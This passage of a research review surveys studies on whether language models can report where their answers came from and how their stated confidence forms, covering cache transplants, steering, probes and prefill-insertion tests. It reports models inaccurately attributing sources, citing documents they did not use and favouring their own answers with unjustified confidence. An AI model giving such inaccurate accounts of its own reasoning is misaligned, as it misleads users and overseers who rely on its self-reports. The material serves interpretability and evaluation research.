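It isn't clear that the models "forgot" anything in the human sense. The earlier pairs, including the blanks, were part of the same conversation, so the models could in principle still have used them. However, Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length in Ollama, the program that ran the models. Ollama can drop early messages when a conversation exceeds that limit, so some pairs may have been missing by the time of the test, most likely in long conversations with feedback. In that case, part of the decline would reflect the software's settings rather than the models.

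### Confidence in the source judgment

After the delay, a model's confidence did not indicate whether it had identified the source correctly. Within a conversation, average confidence in correct and incorrect judgments differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, models were 0.06 points more confident in correct judgments than in incorrect ones, but with feedback they were 0.06 points less confident, so the two effects nearly cancelled in the average.

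Ratings depended far more on which model was answering. The odds of a higher rating were about 40 times as great for the most confident model as for the least confident. The most confident was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma trained to run at lower numerical precision. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it judged all of its own words to be supplied.

The models also failed to adjust their confidence by source. Without feedback, they were correct roughly twice as often on supplied words as on their own, but they were slightly more confident about their own. A user relying on the confidence ratings could not tell that the models' judgments about their own words were much less reliable.

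Feedback after 10 pairs improved Llama 3.3's discrimination, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, meaning that it tended to be more confident in its wrong judgments than in its right ones. For supplied words alone, however, its confidence became more strongly linked to its accuracy. The low AUROC therefore reflects differences in confidence between the two sources that did not match the differences in accuracy. The AUROC also covers only conversations with at least one error, and Llama 3.3 often made none.

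Ranjan and colleagues also measured how well confidence tracked accuracy separately for each source, using the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. This takes every pairing of a right and a wrong judgment and asks which had the higher confidence:

$$\gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ counts the pairings in which the right judgment had higher confidence, and $D$ those in which the wrong one did. The reported link between confidence and correctness is stronger for supplied words than for self-generated ones, but gamma could be computed in only 4,410 of 9,600 cases. In the rest, the model got every judgment right, got every one wrong, or never varied its confidence. The finding that correctness didn't predict confidence is more reliable because it draws on all 72,000 judgments.

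These are older open models from two families, and the task is deliberately minimal. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters a model uses at a time matters more than its total, because Llama 4, which activates only part of its network for each token, did no better than smaller models. However, one model of that kind is weak evidence. More importantly for questions about provenance, the test concerns memory within a single conversation. A model that writes "sleep" in a blank after "bed" draws on its training, but it isn't making a claim about the world, and it never has to say whether it learned a fact in training or read it in a document.

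### Asking whether an answer came from a document

Afendulev and colleagues did ask that question. They gave four models (7 to 32 billion parameters) one-sentence documents and questions about 155 simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. After each answer, the model had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". As in the Paris example, the expected report was "context" if the document addressed the question, even if what it said was false, and "knowledge" otherwise.

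In most conditions, both the answer and the report were as expected in 92 to 100% of runs. The main exception was the smallest model with documents about a different fact, at 81 to 82%, mostly because it refused to answer. These results look far better than those on the delayed word test, but the conditions were easier because the document was short, the question about the source came immediately, and the model had instructions to use any relevant document. Someone who hadn't seen the model's internal activity could have given the same labels by checking whether the document was on topic. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that source reports are generally reliable. In their main experiments, they edit the model's internal state to find out what such reports depend on.

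Most frontier models did far worse in Zhou, Sang and colleagues' removal test. In that test, checking whether the information is on topic doesn't show whether it made a difference.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on newer closed models. They inserted text into a model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had written that text. For example, if the model reliably chose indie games over blockbusters, the inserted text might argue for blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. It never denied writing its own text, but it identified only 9 to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences as not its own.

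This is the opposite of the delayed word test, where models tended to credit their own words to someone else. The difference may arise because the inserted text appeared where a model's own words normally appear. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the most effective prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed, which suggests that their answers partly reflected the quality of the work.

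A model's predictions can also reflect who wrote a text even when its answers don't. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's responses to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next token with lower entropy, meaning more certainty, when reading its own text. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also found that models could explicitly report inserted text, but through a different mechanism. They measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so it remains open whether a model also states more confidence in a claim merely because it wrote the surrounding text.

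### Does a source report require introspection?

A model might correctly report who supplied a piece of information by examining its own processing or by rereading the conversation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling such a report introspective. Under *privileged access*, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. Under *second-order computation*, the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing".

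The second condition is much harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal activity exceeds some threshold. The rule would have privileged access and could be very accurate, but it wouldn't represent the activity as its own.

The word-pair test doesn't meet even the first condition, because anyone with the transcript can see which pairs had blanks. The same goes for the "context or knowledge" test. This needn't matter to a user if the reports are true, but neither rereading the document nor checking it for support can reveal post-rationalisation.

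Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, argue that models can monitor the competition between memory and context. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with false claims attached, such as that New York is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the true and false answers registered in the model's internal activity and sorted each measurement into low, medium or high. They then showed the model 30 questions labeled with these levels, without explaining the labels, and had it predict the labels for new questions, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

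Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the same labels using only the fixed vectors with which the model begins processing two names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Model | Answer whose strength is predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | True | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | False | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | True | 48% | 57% |
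| Gemma 3 27B | False | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the model from only 30, so the table doesn't compare them on equal terms. It does show that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, perhaps because models recall facts about common names more easily. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity while keeping the text fixed, and the predictions shifted. Singh and colleagues reply that this change could have affected what the model computed about the names, which would shift the predictions without any self-monitoring.

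Singh and colleagues made a more even comparison for an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which used labels derived from a model's activity on short moral scenarios. Classifiers given as many examples as the model matched or beat it. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the scenarios' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

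The last disputed test does require privileged access. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues largely reproduced this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. They then told each model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept, without changing its internal activity directly. Llama and Qwen still often reported an injected thought. When the models could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them, none of the three could reliably tell this from an internal change.

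The models may therefore have detected something unusual without identifying where it came from. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two cases apart. They couldn't test the version of Claude from the original experiment, so their result doesn't rule out that it could already tell them apart.

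## Experiments on the model's internal state

A model's correct report of where its answer came from doesn't show how it produced that report. A model that attributes "Paris" to the document may have looked at the document again when asked, or it may have kept some record from when it answered. The transcript is the same in both cases. With open models, however, researchers can change what the model has stored without changing the conversation, then see whether the report changes.

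### The key-value cache

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through several dozen layers. At each layer, it also stores two more vectors for the token, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine how much information to take from each earlier token's value. The stored keys and values make up the *key-value cache*, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

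A token's stored vectors can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The same question, "What is the capital of France?", therefore leaves different vectors in the cache after a document about France than after a sentence about snow. Afendulev and colleagues used this to separate the document in a model's context from the state the model computed while answering.

They considered three ways in which a model could produce a source report:

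- It re-reads the document when someone asks about the source.
- It judges the answer against its memory. "Tokyo" isn't what it remembers as the capital of France, so that answer must have come from a document.
- It reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

### Changing the document after the answer

The researchers tested two models from each of the OLMo and Qwen3 families, one with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They let each model answer, edited the cache, and then asked for the source.

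In one test, the model has instructions to follow any relevant document. Given a document that reads "The capital of France is Tokyo", it answers "Tokyo". The researchers then delete the document's vectors or replace them with those of "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If the model re-read the document, it would find no support for "Tokyo" and should stop naming the document as its source. In the reverse test, the model receives the sentence about Canada and answers "Paris" from memory. The researchers then replace that sentence with "The capital of France is Paris".

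None of these edits changed any source report in any of the four models. The models quoted the replacement documents correctly when asked, so they could read them. Deletion is a slightly weaker test than replacement, because when Qwen3-32B was asked to repeat a deleted document, it reconstructed the text from its own answer in 26% of runs.

The result shows that re-reading the document can't be the whole explanation for the model's report. The document could still have influenced the report, because the model had already processed the question and answer with the original document in its context, and the researchers didn't change the vectors it computed for them.

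### Transplanting the question and answer

The model could still be judging its answer against memory, since "Tokyo" remains wrong after the document is removed. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, the model reads that the capital of France is Paris, answers "Paris" and names the document as its source. In the other, it reads "Snow melted slowly on the hills", answers "Paris" and names its own knowledge as its source.

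They then copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other. The two documents had the same number of tokens, so every later word was at the same position in both runs and the vectors needed no adjustment. The text of the receiving run, including its document, did not change.

The source report followed the donor in 100% of eligible pairs, in both directions and in all four models. When the prompt contained only the sentence about snow, the model reported after the transplant that "Paris" came from the document. Transplants between two runs with the same kind of document changed no reports. Comparing the answer with memory can't explain these results, because "Paris" matches the model's memory equally well in the donor and recipient runs. When Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the single sentences, 97 to 100% of reports followed the donor.

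The effect can make the model contradict plain evidence in the prompt. In another test, the researchers took only the question's vectors from a run with a neutral sentence and transplanted them into a run where the document said "Tokyo" and the model had answered "Tokyo". In 97% of runs, Qwen3-8B then attributed "Tokyo" to its own knowledge, though it could still find "Tokyo" in the document. The larger Qwen model did this in only 26% of runs, so the question's vectors don't always suffice.

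When both runs had answered correctly, however, transplanting the question alone changed at least 75% of reports in three of the four models, and transplanting the answer alone changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore forms before the model writes the first word of its answer. The trace may record only whether the document covers the question. It could also record whether the model copied from the document, because the researchers' "question" portion includes the last tokens before the answer, where the model selects its first word and could be choosing between sources.

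### Steering and clamping

A transplant replaces everything stored about the question and answer, including much that has nothing to do with the source. To isolate the relevant part, the researchers took the average difference between value vectors from runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted this difference after the model had answered:

$$d=\operatorname{mean}\left(V_{\text{supporting}}-V_{\text{irrelevant}}\right),\qquad V'=V\pm\alpha d$$

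This is called *steering*. The number $\alpha$ sets its strength, and at $\alpha=1$ the change is as large as the average natural difference. The researchers computed $d$ from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and languages, and tested it on others, such as painters and inventors. They did this only with the two smaller models. The table shows how often the report changed.

| Document and change in the report | Model | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ |
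|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: "knowledge" to "context" | OLMo-3-7B | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant: "knowledge" to "context" | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| False: "context" to "knowledge" | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 60.5% | 100% |
| False: "context" to "knowledge" | Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |

Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1% of reports, so the direction of the change matters. But steering worked reliably only at two or three times the natural difference, and an exaggerated signal might affect the report in ways that an ordinary one doesn't.

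The *clamping* experiment avoids this problem because it uses only values that occur in real runs. The researchers first transplanted the full question and answer, which changes every report. They then restored one component of each vector, the part along the fitted direction, to what it had been in the recipient. For a value vector, with $u$ as the fitted direction scaled to length 1, this gives

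$$v_{\text{clamp}}=v_D-\langle v_D,u\rangle u+\langle v_R,u\rangle u$$

Here $v_D$ comes from the donor and $v_R$ from the recipient, and the angle brackets measure how far a vector extends along $u$. Everything except the component along $u$ still comes from the donor. If the source report depends on that component, the transplant should stop working.

When the researchers restored this component in both keys and values, the share of reports that changed fell from 100% to 1.1% for OLMo and to 0% for Qwen. Copying only the donor's component into an otherwise unchanged recipient changed 97.9% of reports for OLMo and 100% for Qwen. As a control, they repeated both tests with other directions that captured about as much of the difference between the two runs. Restoring those directions still left 100% of reports changed for OLMo and 94.7% for Qwen, and copying them alone changed 0% and 2.6%.

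With only the values restored, half of OLMo's reports and a third of Qwen's still changed, so the keys also carry some of the information.

### Switching the source of the answer

Afendulev and colleagues tested whether the same direction also affects which source the model answers from. If it does, the report is more than a label the model attaches afterwards. They steered the model while it read the question and wrote its answer. The document said "Tokyo", so the answer showed which source the model had used.

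The prompt included instructions that opposed the steering, to make the test harder. It told the model to follow the document when the steering was toward memory, and warned that the document might contain errors when the steering was toward the document. Each cell shows how often the answer switched, then how often it switched when the model was steered in random directions instead.

| Steered toward | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
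|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70.9%, 1.6% | 51.2%, 4.1% |
| Document | 85.3%, 23.6% | 72.8%, 3.2% |

Steering had a weaker effect on answers than on reports, but it mostly switched answers far more often than random directions did. The exception was OLMo when steered toward the document, where random directions switched nearly a quarter of answers. OLMo's tendency to answer from memory was apparently easy to disrupt, whatever the direction. Steering also damaged up to 9% of answers, which then contained neither "Tokyo" nor "Paris".

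The experiment measured only the answers. It would be useful to know whether a model steered from "Tokyo" to "Paris" then attributes "Paris" to its own knowledge. That attribution would be correct, although the model had not used that source without steering.

### Availability or use

The trace could record that the document contained an answer, that the model used it, or both. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't settle this. In one comparison, they kept the document the same and changed only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. After subtracting the instruction's effect with an irrelevant document, they obtained a new direction that partly matched the original one, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.57 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

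Steering only the answer's values along this new direction changed all of Qwen's reports from "context" to "knowledge" when the document was false, but changed only 2.5% from "knowledge" to "context" when the document was irrelevant. Because the same information was available in both runs, this is some evidence that using a source affects the model's internal state separately from having it available. But the answers also differed, so the new direction may partly represent the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris".

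The findings are limited further because the researchers used only one wording to ask for the source and kept only runs in which both the answer and the source report were as expected before any edit. This selection makes the effect of an edit easy to see, but it excludes every case in which the model misreported its source without an edit. The experiments therefore explain how a model produces an expected report on a simple task, but not why frontier models so often failed to name a suggestion that had changed their answer.

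These experiments also bear on whether source reports are introspective. The model's report changed while the text stayed the same, so the report depends on the model's internal state and not only on the text. In an ordinary run, however, the text produces that state, so someone with the transcript could still usually predict the report.

### How a model decides to cite

A citation within a model's answer is also a claim about the source. Van Dort and Heuss traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds one. Before each simple question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", they gave the model either a sentence containing the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or a similar sentence on another subject. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model favored opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence.

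The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most influential places. An early layer adds information to "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and the model carries this information to the same word in the question. Copying the activity at the question's "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both. The middle layers then combine many smaller contributions. Disrupting one attention head in these layers, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the citation behavior.

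The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. One would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The researchers could also change citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and reducing others to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. These results fit a citation process that runs partly alongside answering, which is one way post-rationalised citations could arise.

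Van Dort and Heuss describe the process as shallow matching of names, but their comparison can't fully establish that. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a model that matched names would behave the same as one that checked whether the document answered the question. A better test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The main experiments on source reports also used irrelevant documents about other subjects, so the trace in the question's vectors could partly be a record that "France" appeared in the document.

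The study also covers only one model, and it didn't map how the model produces the answer, so the overlap between answering and citing remains unknown. The practical gains were small on harder questions that require several documents, where the same 20% increase raised the share of responses that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Detecting the source with a probe

Researchers looked for signs of where an answer came from in a model's internal activity before they tried to manipulate those signs. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from that activity. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters statements that contradicted the models' memory, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". The model then completed a sentence about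 the same fact, and the probe had to predict whether the model would follow the statement or its memory.

The highest accuracy was 87%, with Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative activity was at the words that name the relation, such as "is a citizen of", which come before the answer. A probe on the first word of the prompt, which precedes the false information, did no better than chance. The study found a correlation and didn't test whether the models used this information.

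All of those examples involved a conflict, so the probe might detect the conflict or how the model resolves it. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflicts by making only one source available. They removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model could recall it without help, and left it in otherwise. They then asked the model to supply the name.

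The probes reached macro-F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each source and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

This design also has a confound. The model knew every fact it answered from memory and none of those it answered from the passage. A probe could therefore score well by detecting familiarity, much as the change in entropy in *Cited but Unused* partly separated known facts from unknown ones. However, Brink and colleagues report that their probe, without retraining, also beat the earlier probe on that study's conflicts. In those cases the model had an answer in memory whichever source it followed, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

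The experiments with altered dates found that token probabilities with the passages present gave almost no clue to the source. The probes indicate that the model nevertheless contains this information, but they don't establish whether it affects the model's stated confidence.

### When confidence forms

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it, by looking back at the question and answer, or forms an evaluation while answering, stores it, and retrieves it later. The transplant experiments addressed nearly the same question about sources.

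The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with no documents provided. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer and a line break, followed by instructions for rating its confidence and a colon, after which the model wrote the rating. At the line break, the model had not yet processed the instructions, so any evaluation stored there must have formed without a request.

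Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed the rating, but in later layers (30 to 35). This is consistent with the model storing an evaluation at the line break and retrieving it at the colon. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also transplanted the model's state at the line break from one question's run into another's. Transplants from a low-confidence run into a high-confidence one lowered the recipient's confidence rating, and transplants in the other direction raised it. These shifts were larger than those from transplants between runs with similar confidence, which controlled for general disruption.

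To trace how information moves between tokens, the researchers blocked the model from using particular earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as a control. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

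These percentages are modest, and the route was harder to find with the original, longer prompt, where blocking access to the line break had no effect. The researchers attribute this to information passing through the more than one hundred tokens in between. They consider stored confidence the main route but not necessarily the only one. The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, although other tokens in Magistral carried enough of the same information to hide some effects.

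### More than token probability

The stored evaluation reflects more than how likely the answer's words were. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Changing the state just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, did not affect the rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from generating it.

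In the same experiments, however, average token probability predicted correct answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. A richer signal therefore isn't necessarily more accurate, and some of what the line break adds could be a bias in how the model rates itself.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of such a bias in smaller models. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, they took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply when it should have risen. The researchers used these cases to find the components that had raised confidence in the wrong answer. Most were in the middle and late layers, and largely the same components appeared across three sets of questions.

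Adjusting ten of these components cut Qwen's ECE on one set from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, replacing their activity with a fixed average cut it from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16 and an ECE of zero. The change may therefore have lowered Llama's confidence on all answers to match its overall accuracy, without helping it separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A milder adjustment gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146.

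Both accounts can be right. A model might store a fairly informative evaluation after the answer, then inflate it when converting it to a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets the evidence this way, as a failure to read out information the model has. It cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal directions for calibration and for stated confidence are at right angles, so moving along one needn't change the other.

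### Acting on confidence

A model's internal confidence has limited practical importance if it affects only the confidence number the model writes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also affects the model's decision to answer. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four choices, then repeated the questions with a fifth choice to abstain.

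GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would answer or abstain in the second. The researchers calculated this confidence from token probabilities, which they had adjusted on other questions to match accuracy. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models they analyzed, even though it was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers, so a model can act on a self-assessment that isn't its best available guide to whether it is right.

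As a causal test, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward high or low confidence just before it answered. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence setting and fell to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting, where it attempted many more questions.

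This is strong evidence that the steered state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where it barely did. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, which such a preference would also produce.

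Steering just before the answer can affect abstention here because abstaining is one of the possible answers, and the model chooses it at that point. This is compatible with the other DeepMind study, where changing the state just before the answer didn't affect stated confidence, because a later rating can depend on an evaluation that forms only after the answer exists.

Neither study put documents in the prompt, so they can't show whether the same internal state produced the refusals that unhelpful passages caused in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*.

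### From source to confidence

A model's confidence rating and its report of where its answer came from both seem to depend on internal state that it stored while answering and retrieves when asked.

| | Source report | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Afendulev and colleagues | Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues |
| Main location of the stored state | Question and answer | Line break after the answer |
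| Effect of transplanting it | 97–100% of reports follow the donor | Ratings shift toward the donor's confidence |
| Documents in the prompt | One per question | None |
| Size of models | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 7 to 27 billion parameters |

The line break draws on the answer's vectors, which contain part of the source trace. Information about the source is therefore available when the model forms its confidence, but the model may not use it. In Gemma, probes could detect confidence even at tokens where steering had no effect on the rating, so information can be present without influencing the output.

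No published experiment appears to have tested whether the source trace affects stated confidence. One of the closest results is the Shakespeare experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, in which unrelated text changed a model's ratings of identical reasoning, but that text was not a source for the answer. Another, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), examines conflicts between memory and context through *entropy neurons*, which affect how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, but it covers which answer the model generates rather than the confidence it states.

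Existing methods could directly test whether the source trace affects stated confidence. A researcher could let a model answer, steer its source trace from "knowledge" to "context", and then ask for its confidence instead of its source. The answer and the document would stay the same, so a higher rating would mean that the model's confidence depends partly on the source trace. If the rating didn't change, the model could identify its sources correctly without using that information to rate its confidence.

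The choice of questions would matter, because some change in confidence would be appropriate on the rodeo question but not on the capital of France. For the rodeo question, the test would need to pair runs in which the model guessed "Idaho" unaided with runs in which it read "Idaho" in the article.

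## Experiments that change the wording and keep the evidence fixed

In a wording experiment, researchers leave a passage or an answer as it is and change what the prompt calls it. Because the evidence stays the same, it can't explain any change in the model's confidence. These experiments need access only to the prompt, so they also work on closed models, whereas steering a model's source trace requires access to its internal state.

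Researchers need these experiments because a model can hedge in the right places without tracking where its answers come from. Suppose it writes "Idaho" after a search and "I think it's Idaho" without one. It may be less certain when it has only its memory. But it may also have learned to write confidently after a label such as "search result", which the search added to the prompt. Or it may be copying the tone of the retrieved text, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain "I think". Across different questions, a model may also hedge whenever a question looks obscure, whether or not it has a document.

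These explanations predict different failures. A model that responds to the label will sound certain after a search that found nothing useful, while one that responds to apparent difficulty will hedge about an obscure fact it has just read.

### The same answer from the model or the user

The most direct evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed models a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On multiple-choice questions, they tested all four options this way.

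The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and measured confidence in three ways. In the first, the model gave a percentage. In the second, it chose a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". In the third, called P(True), the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability it assigned to "true". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn.

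| Questions | Models | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), multiple choice | Six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

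The difference in stated percentage varied widely between models. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

Every multiple-choice option appeared in both turns, so the turn gave no evidence about whether an option was right. Higher confidence in one turn is therefore an error. It is also the opposite of what we would expect from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

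As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by between 0.098 and 0.261, depending on the measure. Much of that improvement may come from a general drop in confidence. Only one option in four is right, so confidence in the four options should total 100%, but it totaled between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. Almost anything that lowers confidence would bring the total closer to 100%. The remedy did seem to help with some wrong answers, for which confidence was as high as 60% in the assistant's turn and near zero in the user's.

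The prompts also differed in more than the speaker. The researchers asked for a percentage for "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and they changed the opening instruction too. The experiment shows that the framing as a whole matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the change of speaker.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and attributed the same position to the model's own earlier answer, the user or another AI. Positions presented as the model's own had more influence, measured by shifts in the model's probabilities over a seven-point scale, and Wang and Koch conclude that the word "your" causes the effect. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the shifts can't be scored for accuracy, and the finding may not extend to facts. Another effect in the same paper, in which models shifted less toward more distant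 opinions, mostly failed to appear on factual questions.

A model can also favor its own answers when nobody identifies the author. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They placed an answer where the model's own guess would normally go and let the model write only its confidence. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Kim and Kang note that this may reflect agreement with what the model already believes. Such agreement can't explain the difference between turns, though, because the answer text was the same in both.

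The wording of a correct answer also affects confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models' confidence was 11.4 points higher for the main form than for the first listed alternative. The main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. An experiment on labels therefore has to keep both the meaning and the exact wording of the answer fixed.

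### Users, documents and the model's own knowledge

In ordinary use, a model often has to weigh a user's claim and a document against what it remembers. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families do this, using multiple-choice questions from GSM8K and from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

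Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no added claim. Four had a single claim, right or wrong, attributed to the user or to a document. The other eight had one claim attributed to the user and one to a document, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. User and document claims used matching templates, so they differed mainly in attribution.

Li and colleagues then estimated how each source affected the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

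$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_P P+\delta_U U+\beta_U UU_c+\delta_D D+\beta_D DD_c$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the model answers correctly unaided, $U$ is 1 if the user makes a claim, and $D$ is 1 if the document makes one. $U_c$ and $D_c$ are 1 if the corresponding claim is correct. The *odds ratio* $e^{\delta_U+\beta_U}$ is the factor by which a correct user claim multiplies the odds of a correct answer. A ratio of 10 would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The table gives odds ratios for four models on CommonsenseQA.

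| Model | Own knowledge | User | Document | User ÷ document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.95 | 7.88 | 10.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama3-70B, before instruction training | 14.35 | 12.92 | 10.58 | 1.22 |
| Llama3-70B, after instruction training | 17.33 | 6.99 | 8.09 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 17.44 | 11.37 | 22.46 | 0.51 |

The ratio in the last column is below 1 when a document has more influence than a user. It was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and averaged 0.895. Post-training increased the influence of documents relative to users. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen family.

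Li and colleagues also divided each model's odds ratios by their total to estimate its relative reliance on each source. The model's own knowledge accounted for 44.3% of the total on average, ranging from 37.7% for the Llama family to 77.1% for GPT-4o and its smaller version.

These ratios describe only correct claims. Wrong claims easily misled most models. On average, they kept a correct answer only 31 to 41% of the time when a single source contradicted it, but adopted a correct claim 78 to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong. When instructed to answer only from its own knowledge, Qwen3-8B kept 57% of its correct answers, up from 45%.

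The preference for documents was largest when the claim only named an answer. When GPT-4o wrote claims that referred to details of the question, the average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.84 to 0.99 on GSM8K. A label may therefore matter less on a full passage than on a one-line assertion.

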